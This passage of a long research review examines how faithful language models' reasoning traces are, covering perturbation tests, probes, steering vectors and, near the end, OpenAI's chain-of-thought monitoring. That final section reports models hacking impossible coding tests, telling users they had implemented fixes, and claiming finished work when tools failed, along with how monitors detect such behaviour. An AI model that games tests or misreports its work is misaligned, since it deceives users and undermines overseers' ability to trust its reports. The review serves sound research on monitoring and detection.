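The tests so far leave the model to write its own trace. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues changed the traces of Claude models and checked whether the answers changed too. Their alterations became standard tests of causal importance:

| Change to the trace | What it suggests if the answer stays the same |
| --- | --- |
| Cut it off early and make the model answer | The model didn't need the rest |
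| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model didn't rely on that step, or it corrected the mistake |
| Reword it | The exact wording held no hidden information |
| Replace it with filler, such as a row of dots | The model didn't need the content, though it may have needed the extra tokens |

According to Young, the study mainly found that the trace's effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. Faithfulness therefore depends on the combination of model and question, and a single score for a model can be misleading. Du and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that traces may be less faithful in larger models. However, larger models can answer more questions without writing a trace, so the questions may have been too easy to require one.

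Results from inserting mistakes are the hardest to interpret. In Tsui's experiments, reasoning models recovered from nearly all the simple errors placed in their responses. A model that corrects "3 + 4 = 6" and continues with 7 has used the trace, but it gives the same answer as if it had ignored the trace.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

Cutting off a trace also underestimates the importance of steps that help later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its methods with the question of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first worked toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits.

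Suppose the next sentence in such a trace is a plan to convert the number to decimal as a check. If the model has to answer immediately after that sentence, it will probably still answer 20, and the sentence will seem useless. If the model can continue, it may do the conversion and reach 19. In that case the plan led to the correction, even though the answer changed only during the calculation.

Bogdan and colleagues compared the two ways of measuring importance on 20 traces from a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. The traces answered ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. At each sentence, they forced the model to answer 100 times and let it continue 100 times. For the continuations, they compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a clearly different meaning.

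Calculations had the largest effect when the model was forced to answer. When it could continue, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more effect than calculations or recalled facts. This suggests that much of the calculation follows from decisions written earlier, and that some backtracking changes the direction of the reasoning.

Their score measures how different the two sets of answers are, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

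D = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a with a replacement sentence, and q(a) is its probability with the original. Suppose the right answer and one wrong answer each have a 50% probability with a replacement. D is then about 0.51 whether the original sentence raises the right answer's probability to 90% or lowers it to 10%. Du and colleagues criticize the measure because it can't show whether a sentence helped or hurt.

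Bogdan and colleagues also studied attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Some components concentrated on a few earlier sentences, usually ones that made plans, expressed doubt or checked a result. Disabling these components hurt accuracy more than disabling others at random. They also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later text. The results broadly agreed with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, so the methods often disagree about individual sentences.

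### The potential of a partial trace

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple (2026) measure progress towards the right answer directly. They define the potential of a partial trace as the chance that the model will answer correctly if it continues from there, and estimate it by sampling 128 continuations and counting the right answers.

One problem they discuss can be solved with the identity

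n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

Suppose the task is to find the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1. With n = 28, the identity gives 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. Here are some invented results for one trace:

| Text written so far | Right answers in 128 continuations | Potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question | 32 | 25% |
| An attempt to estimate the root by rounding | 16 | 12.5% |
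| The identity | 120 | 93.75% |
| The identity with n = 28 substituted | 124 | about 97% |

Bachmann and colleagues call the rounding a tangent, meaning a step that lowers the chance of success, and they call the identity an insight. Substituting 28 adds little potential because the model would nearly always do it anyway, but the solution still needs that step. A small change in potential therefore doesn't mean that a step is unnecessary. Du and colleagues make the same point about their own, very similar measure.

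Bachmann and colleagues calculated potentials for traces that reached right answers on the 2024 AIME. They give the share of traces that showed each pattern:

| Model | Tangents | Insights | Steady rise | Late spikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 18% | 36% | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 41% | 55% | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 40% | 37% | 17% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 33% | 46% | 15% | 6% |
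| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 62% | 42% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 40% | 45% | 20% |

The paper concludes that reasoning models go on more tangents, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Both Llama models, which are not reasoning models, went on more tangents than Qwen3-32B. The difference between model families seems at least as large as the difference that reasoning makes.

A late spike in the potential usually indicates a guess. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long argument that never improved its chances of a correct answer, then gave the correct answer, 80, and wrote that the argument didn't support it. Such guesses inflate pass@k, as Wen and colleagues argued, and the potential can reveal them without a judge assessing the mathematics.

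Some increases in potential came at steps that looked trivial. When one small Qwen2.5 model set up a system of equations and solved for the first unknown, its potential changed little. It rose much more when the model substituted that value to find the second unknown, which most people would find easier. Bachmann and colleagues call such increases jumps and attribute them to difficulties peculiar to the model. The step that looks hardest is therefore not always the decisive one.

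### Giving one model's trace to another

Bachmann and colleagues also gave a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's trace and had it finish the solution. As little as the first 20% of the trace was enough for the weaker model to solve problems it had failed before. Qwen3-0.6B benefited most from the traces of the larger Qwen3-32B, but it also improved with traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which are written quite differently.

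This is good evidence that the text contains information that other models can use. If GPT-OSS-20B had stored its intermediate results in a private code, a model from another company should have gained little from them. The result doesn't establish that the trace is faithful, because a trace can be useful to another model even if it doesn't show how GPT-OSS-20B reached its answer.

### Picking out the important steps by reading

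Even if the text of a trace is useful to other models, a careful reader may miss the steps that mattered. The judges that Du and colleagues tested often did, partly because important steps are rare. In responses from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps lastingly changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

Even judges trained for the task did well only on responses with a wrong final answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55–60% were in fact important in these responses, compared with 8–16% in responses with a correct answer. Wrong responses may be easier because the important step is often the answer itself. The small model frequently made up a wrong answer at the end, and a judge can find that step without understanding the rest. In correct responses, the important steps are more likely to be discoveries. Their importance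 depends on what the model would otherwise have done, which the text doesn't record.

Among the correct responses, steps that expressed doubt were often important, which agrees with Bogdan and colleagues. With thinking mode on, calculations were often important too. The two studies used different models and measures, so this doesn't contradict the finding about planning, but it is a reason not to assume that a sentence is important because of its type.

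### Training on the wrong traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trace has to be about the problem. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that adds the number of steps taken to reach each cell to an estimate of the number remaining, then explores the cell with the lowest total.

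Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5). When the algorithm considers the cell (1, 4), it writes "create 1 4 c1 c2", where c1 means it has taken one step and c2 means it has at least two left. When it explores the cell, it writes a similar line beginning with "close". A program can check every line of such a trace, which nobody can do for a trace in English.

The researchers then gave each maze the trace from a different maze but kept its correct path. These swapped traces looked normal and contained nothing useful about the maze in question. Each model trained on 500,000 examples:

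| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Valid traces among those | Correct paths, unfamiliar cave-like mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

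Writing a trace helped a lot, but in all of these comparisons a trace about the wrong maze helped at least as much as a correct one. The swapped models must have worked out the path in a way their traces didn't describe. They may have used the extra passes through the network that writing a long text provides. If so, the form of the text still matters for at least some models, because Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model gained nothing from traces made of placeholder tokens.

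Swapping a small share of the traces made the model less accurate, and accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent but don't have to be correct. However, the initial drop also suggests that models trained on correct traces use what the traces contain, since otherwise a few wrong traces should have done little harm.

They also argue that the link between trace and answer is weak even after training on correct traces, since some correct paths follow invalid traces. In one experiment with mazes harder than those in training, only 52–62% of correct paths had a valid trace. This standard is very strict, however, because one wrong line makes the whole trace invalid. A trace with 700 lines, each right 99.9% of the time, would be entirely valid only about half the time. Many of the invalid traces might therefore be mostly sound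 searches with a small error.

The paper's claim that trace length has little to do with difficulty also needs qualifying, because length can be a good guide to difficulty on problems like those in the training data. For the model trained on mazes without loops, the rank correlation between trace length and difficulty was 0.98 on new mazes of the same kind and 0.02 on mazes with loops.

### Should traces count as thought?

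In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, argue more broadly that people should stop describing these intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. In their view, the description gives users false confidence in the answers and leads researchers to treat longer traces as evidence of greater effort and readable traces as explanations.

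They object to treating raw traces as meaningful to the user, but not to research on how the tokens help the model, such as *Thought Anchors*. They also exclude tool calls from the objection, since these have effects outside the model. They ask whether the prompt and the trace lead to the answer by steps that someone can check.

They apply this to DeepSeek's "aha moment". A person's "aha" may mark a sudden change of mind, but they argue that after a model writes it, the next pass differs only by one more token in the input. This is a fair objection to taking the word at face value, but it doesn't show that the word is uninformative, because the network may have written it in response to an error it had detected. Researchers can measure whether such a word is informative in a given model, as Kou and colleagues did by inserting errors.

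The maze results are also limited as evidence about large models. The main models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they had never learned any human language. The main reason to expect large models' traces to be readable in the ordinary sense is that those models have learned to use words as people do, and this reason doesn't apply to the maze models. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they trained Qwen3-8B, which had learned from human text, on the mazes, but they again chose the training traces themselves. The experiments prove that a useful trace can be irrelevant to the problem, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such traces.

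Their reinforcement learning experiment is closer to ordinary training, because GRPO rewarded the answers without prescribing the traces. For the model trained on correct traces from mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Accuracy also rose for the model trained on mazes without loops, but nearly all its traces stayed valid. The same training method can therefore make traces less valid or leave them mostly valid, depending on the setting, and a rise in accuracy isn't enough to tell which is happening.

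## Measurements inside the network compared with the text

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers can use for that token and for later ones. With an open model, researchers can record these numbers at any point, even before the trace begins. They may therefore be able to tell whether the activations already encoded the answer, 408, when the model started writing the steps for 17 × 24, which they can't learn from the text.

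### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. To train one, researchers collect many traces, record the activations at chosen points and label each point with the property, such as whether the answer just written is right. The simplest probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. The researchers then test the probe on new questions. If it does clearly better than guessing, the activations contain information about the property.

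If a probe can read information from a network's activations, that doesn't show that the network uses it. A probe might be able to read that 17 × 24 is a multiple of 3 because the network represents 24 in a way that includes its factors. The network could still compute the product without using that fact. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

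*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a certain pattern to the activations of a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model made it backtrack much more. But the pattern was a poor probe for backtracking in the text, because it was present at many points where the model didn't backtrack and sometimes absent where it did.

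A powerful probe can also mislead, because it can compute the property itself from information about the question even when the network hasn't computed it. Simple probes are less likely to do this.

### When the answer is readable before the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning "performative" when a model is internally confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond contains hard science questions that usually take several steps. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

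- **Probe:** a classifier reads the activations for all the text so far.
- **Forced answering:** the researchers cut the trace off and make the model choose at once.
- **Monitor:** another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and predicts the choice, or replies "N/A" if the text doesn't yet favour one.

On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the science questions, all three started much lower and improved more gradually. The researchers measured the difference by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A score near zero means that they improved at about the same rate:

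| Model | Recall questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on science questions is still about half its score on recall questions. The GPT-OSS science score is also less reliable, because the probes were trained only on recall questions. On science questions, the GPT-OSS probe predicted the final choice correctly just 51% of the time, averaged over the trace.

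A model can keep writing long after the probe can read its answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. In one of these traces, on the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the model's final choice hardly changed.

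Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence would have saved 68% of the tokens on recall questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. On science questions, a threshold of 80% would have saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. So even on the questions where Boppana and colleagues consider the reasoning genuine, much of the text may come after the answer is fairly settled. (Their abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30% "with similar accuracy", so the figures depend on how much accuracy one is willing to lose.)

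Smaller models seem to depend more on their traces. Averaged over the whole trace, probes predicted the final choice on recall questions 55% of the time for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for one with 32 billion and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1. This fits the earlier point that larger models can answer more questions without writing a trace first.

### Is it really a performance?

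The word "performative" suggests more than the measurements show. Part of the gap arises because the monitor was instructed to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. A trace that honestly sets out the options before choosing one would also produce a gap.

Continuing to check an answer at 90% confidence can be sensible too. In another example, on a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. The model then identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. If the model had stopped at 90%, it would have given the Python 2 answer.

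Boppana and colleagues conclude that their probe reads the answer from the network rather than computing it, because the same kind of probe trained on random labels predicted new cases no better than chance. This control shows little, since no classifier can predict random labels on new questions, however much it computes. Forced answering is better evidence, because the model itself could often give its final answer when made to answer early.

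Suppose the question about 17 × 24 offered the choices 398, 408, 418 and 428. If a probe picked out 408 before the first step, the network probably had enough information to answer without the trace. If the probe's prediction moved towards 418 after the mistaken 78 and back to 408 after the correction, the correction probably affected the answer. An early 408 wouldn't prove that the network didn't use the steps, because it could still have computed its final answer from the written 340 and 68.

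### Whether doubt in the text matches doubt inside

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether models write about changing their minds when the probe is already confident. The monitor marked each step in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realization. DeepSeek-R1's recall traces had 2.0 such steps per 100 when the probe stayed confident throughout and 4.5 otherwise. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

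According to the paper's abstract, changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but a twofold difference is much weaker than that. Confident traces still contained nearly half as many changes of course, so a single "wait" is weak evidence that the network was uncertain. The less confident traces probably also came from harder questions.

The timing is even less clear. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. GPT-OSS did so 59% of the time after a shift and 35% otherwise. On science questions, the pattern disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS, and changing the window length changed the results substantially.

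### Reading whether an intermediate answer is right

A model could correct itself more reliably if it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the activations of five distilled DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B contain this information, using three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model extract the answer from each part and mark it right or wrong. A probe then predicted each mark from the reasoning model's activations at the end of that part.

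They scored the probes by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 0.80 to 0.84 in mathematics and 0.67 in logic. On MATH problems, the probe's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by only 3 percentage points on average. On the harder AIME problems, the same probe still ranked answers fairly well, at 0.76, but its probabilities were off by 28 points.

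A probe on an ordinary Llama model that hadn't been trained on reasoning traces did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a model to write long traces strengthens its internal signal of whether its answer is right. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the reasoning model's probe probably had far more training examples. The reasoning model gave about six answers per problem, while the ordinary model gave one.

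The researchers also report that a probe can predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has written it. The probe's accuracy rose to 79% by the end of each part and was already within 14 points of that a tenth of the way through. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH problems were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the best result. The ranking scores are better evidence because always predicting "right" can't inflate them, and they also improved as the answer came closer.

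Zhang and colleagues stopped the 8-billion-parameter model at the first answer the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct. This cut the model's tokens on MATH problems by 24%, while accuracy slipped from 88.6% to 88.2%. As a control, they stopped every trace after a fixed number of answers. With a similar number of tokens, this reached about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe. The activations therefore contain useful information about when to stop. They conclude that models don't make full use of this information, which is plausible, since the extra text rarely changed the result.

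### Models with and without "aha" moments

*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared four distilled DeepSeek models, which often write words like "wait" and "hmm", with four ordinary Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes. The tests were knights-and-knaves puzzles and Countdown, each at several difficulty levels.

First, they measured how the models tend to begin a sentence:

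score = log (probability of a conversational opening / probability of a direct reasoning step)

The score averaged below zero for the ordinary models at every difficulty. For the distilled models, it rose more sharply as the puzzles got harder and eventually passed zero. Some of the gap between the groups exists because the researchers chose the words partly by which group used them more. The rise with difficulty is more informative and suggests that the distilled models write more reflection on puzzles that need it.

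They then looked at whether activations separate easy puzzles from hard ones. For each puzzle, the silhouette score compares its average distance a from puzzles of the same difficulty with its average distance b from the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score rose from −0.010 in an early layer to 0.010 at its peak. In the distilled model of that size, it fell from 0.007 to −0.045. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the distilled model comes to treat easy problems as harder and hard ones as easier. This interpretation has very little support, because all of these scores are so close to zero that the activations barely separated the difficulty levels in any layer.

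The paired models were also trained differently, so any internal difference between them may have nothing to do with "aha" moments. Yang and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see whether such moments would appear or disappear.

### Causing and suppressing backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, did make that kind of change. They collected traces on 500 tasks, including logic, probability and creative problems, and had GPT-4o label each passage. They then calculated

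steering vector = average activations around backtracking − average activations overall

To test whether this vector influences backtracking, the researchers added or subtracted it while three distilled models (1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters) wrote their responses to 50 new tasks. Adding the vector increased backtracking, and subtracting it reduced or eliminated backtracking. Vectors for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples worked in the same way. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in a chart, and it measures how often each behaviour occurred, not whether the answers improved.

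The comparison was with the unmodified model, so it doesn't show whether any disturbance of the activations would have made the model backtrack. Ward and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter model by adding random noise, the model's average activations, and vectors for other kinds of reasoning. None had as much effect as the backtracking vector. But noise did noticeably increase the use of "wait", so some reflection words may appear simply because something has disrupted the computation.

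Ward and colleagues got their best results from activations recorded about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. This suggests that the computation leading to backtracking starts before the network writes "wait". The vector derived from these activations didn't directly raise the probability of that word, so it seems to represent something more general than the word itself.

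They then calculated the vector from the original Llama model, before it had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. This vector worked almost as well on the distilled model, but neither vector made the original model backtrack. Training on traces apparently connected a pattern the network already had to a new behaviour. This internal measurement complements Kou and colleagues' finding that most models pick up "wait" from the traces they learn from.

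### The addition study

Circuit tracing is an attempt to follow a computation from the prompt to the answer without choosing in advance which property to look for. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace parts of the network with an approximation that is easier to interpret, then trace how its components affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

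When the model added 36 and 59, two paths worked in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other found its last digit, using a component that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Together they produced 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations. The result shows that a model can give a convincing but wrong account of its own method.

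This is weaker evidence about reasoning traces, because the model wrote no steps before answering and explained its answer only afterwards, when asked. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it could have used those tokens to reach its answer. Even then, the network might have found 15 by a method that the text didn't describe.

The traced paths are also approximate. They come from the replacement components, and this version of the method didn't explain what determined which earlier tokens the model attended to.

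### Detecting unfaithful traces from the inside

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, introduced VERITAS, which translates activations into words and follows them across layers and through the trace. For each layer ℓ, it calculates how a small change in the activations there affects the last layer, L:

J(ℓ) = average over t of Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), summed over all t′ ≥ t

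Here h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token t. With this matrix, the researchers can estimate which words any internal state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

The method divides each trace into five equal stages. For every layer and stage, it compares faithful and unfaithful traces of the same question and finds the words that best distinguish the faithful ones, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then classifies a new trace by how strongly its activations match those words, where they match, and how the match changes.

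The researchers ran it with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful traces and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%:

| Questions | How traces got their labels | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With misleading hints | Faithful if the trace admits relying on the hint | 85.2% | 88.4% |
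| Algebra | Expert judgment | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| Logic | Expert judgment | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| Common misconceptions | Expert judgment | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| Biomedicine | Expert judgment | 64.1% | 62.1% |

The averages are 74.9% and 73.7%, about 9 points above the best competing method for each model. A classifier trained on one of the four expert-labelled sets kept 88–90% of its accuracy when applied to another. Since guessing scores 50%, it lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing.

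The labels limit what can be concluded from these figures. In the first set, every answer followed the hint, and a trace counted as faithful if this was stated in it. A good reader should therefore be able to identify the faithful traces from the text alone. The expert labels are also judgments about traces, not measurements of the computation behind them. The language-model judges used for comparison had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a stronger reader might have done much better.

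A bigger problem is that most of the activations don't come from the models that wrote the traces. Wang and colleagues ran traces from various models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, through the two small models. For most traces, VERITAS therefore measures how a small model processes another model's text. It may be a useful detector, but it can't show where the original model's computation differed from what it wrote.

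The classifier uses only the activations. A separate analysis compared internal and written content directly. On the questions about misconceptions, the two developed more similarly in faithful traces than in unfaithful ones, especially near the end.

### Predicting how much reasoning remains

Activations also contain some information about how long a trace will continue. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Predicting thinking time in Reasoning models*, wanted to give users a progress bar. They defined progress as the number of tokens written so far divided by the number in the finished trace, and trained probes to predict which of ten equal ranges of progress each token falls in.

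The study used 25,000 traces from DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The best probe chose the right range 47% of the time, and its average error was 0.82 of a range, or about 8% of the trace. In a separate test, Qwen models reading partial traces did worse than guessing the average.

The probes were trained on traces of up to 16,000 tokens and failed badly on longer ones, where the same probe was right only 16% of the time and off by 2.87 ranges on average. This is perhaps because it had partly learned to count tokens. In the training traces, a model that had written 10,000 tokens was always at least 62% finished, but in a 30,000-token trace it would be only a third finished. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues found that a more complex probe did count tokens, until they trained it on sections that began at random points.

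A progress bar of this kind would predict when the model will stop writing, but not whether it is getting closer to the right answer. A user would still need other evidence to tell whether a long trace is productive.

### What internal measurements add and what still needs testing

Internal measurements are most useful where the text gives no sign either way, such as before a model has named an answer. They also take little compute, since a trained probe needs no extra text from the model. Boppana and colleagues consider resampling too compute-intensive for a thorough analysis of very large models, but researchers could use a probe to choose which traces to analyze that way. This would help because Du and colleagues found that readers often miss the steps that matter.

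Before using a probe to follow a training run, a developer would need to know whether it still measures the same thing as the model changes. These studies tested finished models, and several of the probes became much less reliable on new tasks or longer traces. The probe that Duan and colleagues used to predict loops also raised many false alarms. A developer would probably have to retrain and recheck a probe at each checkpoint. Otherwise, a change in its readings might only reflect a change in how the activations encode the same information.

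The most useful missing experiment on faithfulness would combine a probe with steering. Researchers could take a trace in which the probe finds 408 before the first step, alter the activations until the probe finds 418, and let the model continue. If the model still reached 408, the early answer wasn't controlling the result. If it wrote plausible steps leading to 418, that would be strong evidence that the early answer was shaping the trace.

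## Reports from developers and government testers on the largest models

Researchers can freely cut, alter and rerun the traces of a small open model, but the largest models belong to companies, which do most of the testing themselves and publish part of the results. Most of the evidence about the largest models therefore comes from their developers and from a government institute that tests them before release.

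### Reading traces during training

OpenAI uses language models to read other models' traces during reinforcement learning and after release. One purpose is to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly. In one trace, the model wrote that it could "attempt to trick" the tests and that its plan was "arguably cheating". The other trace contained no such remark, but the model still hacked the tests and told the user it had implemented the fix.

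A monitor given only the model's actions (its tool calls and final answers) has to recognize the hack from the code. Guan and colleagues found that monitors did much better with the trace alone than with the actions alone, and generally did best with both. An earlier OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues used traces to catch reward hacking during training.

Rewarding or penalizing the text of a trace can make it misleading, so OpenAI's policy is to keep the trace out of the reward. In 2026 the company discovered that it had accidentally broken this policy. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI had graded the traces of GPT-5.4 Thinking, two "mini" models, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 in some training runs. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

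Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, largely accepted this. In the reviewer's personal judgment, OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. Nobody knows how much grading it takes to make a trace less informative, and outsiders can't estimate this well without knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used.

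### How OpenAI measures monitorability

A finding of "no clear reduction" is only as good as the tests behind it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a suite of 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** The researchers change something in the prompt, check whether the model's behaviour changes, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the model. Hint tests belong here. A more natural version adds a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case.
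- **Process:** Experts list every known way to solve a problem whose answer is hard to guess. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for one of these methods. For a question about the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, the experts listed three routes through the theory of relativity.
- **Outcome-property:** The researchers establish some fact about the output without using the trace, and the monitor tries to predict it. If a coding task is impossible but the tests pass, for example, the model must have tampered with them.

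The score for all three, called g-mean², is the square of the one that Hase and Potts used:

g-mean² = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of other cases not flagged)

The score multiplies two rates, so a monitor that catches 80% of cheating and correctly clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flips a coin scores 0.25. Plain accuracy is a poor choice because it depends on how common the behaviour is. If a model cheats 5% of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate. The process tests count only the first rate, because a valid method may still produce a wrong answer through an arithmetic slip.

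Intervention tests need a further correction, because some answers would match a hint by coincidence. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses at random among four options without a hint. With the hint, it follows it 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. It then picks the hinted option 85% of the time, compared with 25% before. The smallest share of those matches that the hint must have caused is

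(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71%

A monitor gets the top sensitivity score if it flags at least that many. In this example the hint caused about 94% of the matches, so a monitor could miss a quarter of them and still get the top score. The researchers chose this lenient standard because, in a real test, they can't tell which matches were coincidences.

The method also works poorly when changing the prompt has almost no effect, because most of the apparent influence is then noise. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and a new filter for such cases.

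### What the suite found

With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, especially when they wrote longer traces. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, though it needed more computing power. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped. Most of that benefit came from the new trace the model wrote before replying, rather than from the reply itself.

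Longer traces probably help with monitoring because a model that writes more usually shows more of its reasoning. But length alone isn't enough, since the models that Anwar and colleagues rewarded only for writing more remained hard to monitor.

Some behaviour was hard to detect from the trace. In one set of tasks, the model sometimes claimed to have finished even though the tools it needed didn't work. Guan and colleagues point out that such a lie takes almost no reasoning. Monitorability was also very low on a test of whether models side with the user in personal disputes, which also takes little reasoning. The suite's results therefore support the view that traces are most informative when the task requires reasoning.

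The process tests come closest to measuring faithfulness. If an answer is hard to guess and every known solution uses one of a few theorems, a model that answers correctly almost certainly used one too. When the trace names that theorem, it describes at least part of the real method. But a capable model might find a solution that the experts missed, and the test doesn't show whether the network needed to write the theorem down.

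Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only OpenAI models as monitors. These monitors may be better at interpreting the writing style of other OpenAI models than that of competitors' models, which would inflate OpenAI's relative scores.

To check that the suite can detect a decline, the researchers deliberately made some models' traces less informative. A broad loss lowered the average score sharply, but a loss confined to a few topics appeared in only one of the 13 evaluations. A narrow effect from the accidental grading could therefore go unnoticed if no test covered it.

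### Monitorability during reinforcement learning

Guan and colleagues tracked the score over two large training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, it rose at the start and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable drop in the middle of the Codex Max run. The score largely rose and fell with the length of the traces. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did little harm, but noted that it had tracked only two runs and that results might differ at a larger scale.

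Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined the early rise in two small open models, a distilled DeepSeek model and Qwen3-4B. They trained each model with GRPO on different kinds of questions for 800 steps and rewarded only right answers and the required format. They then had another model monitor the traces, mostly in hint tests. The table gives the average change in g-mean² on tests of science, programming and general knowledge:

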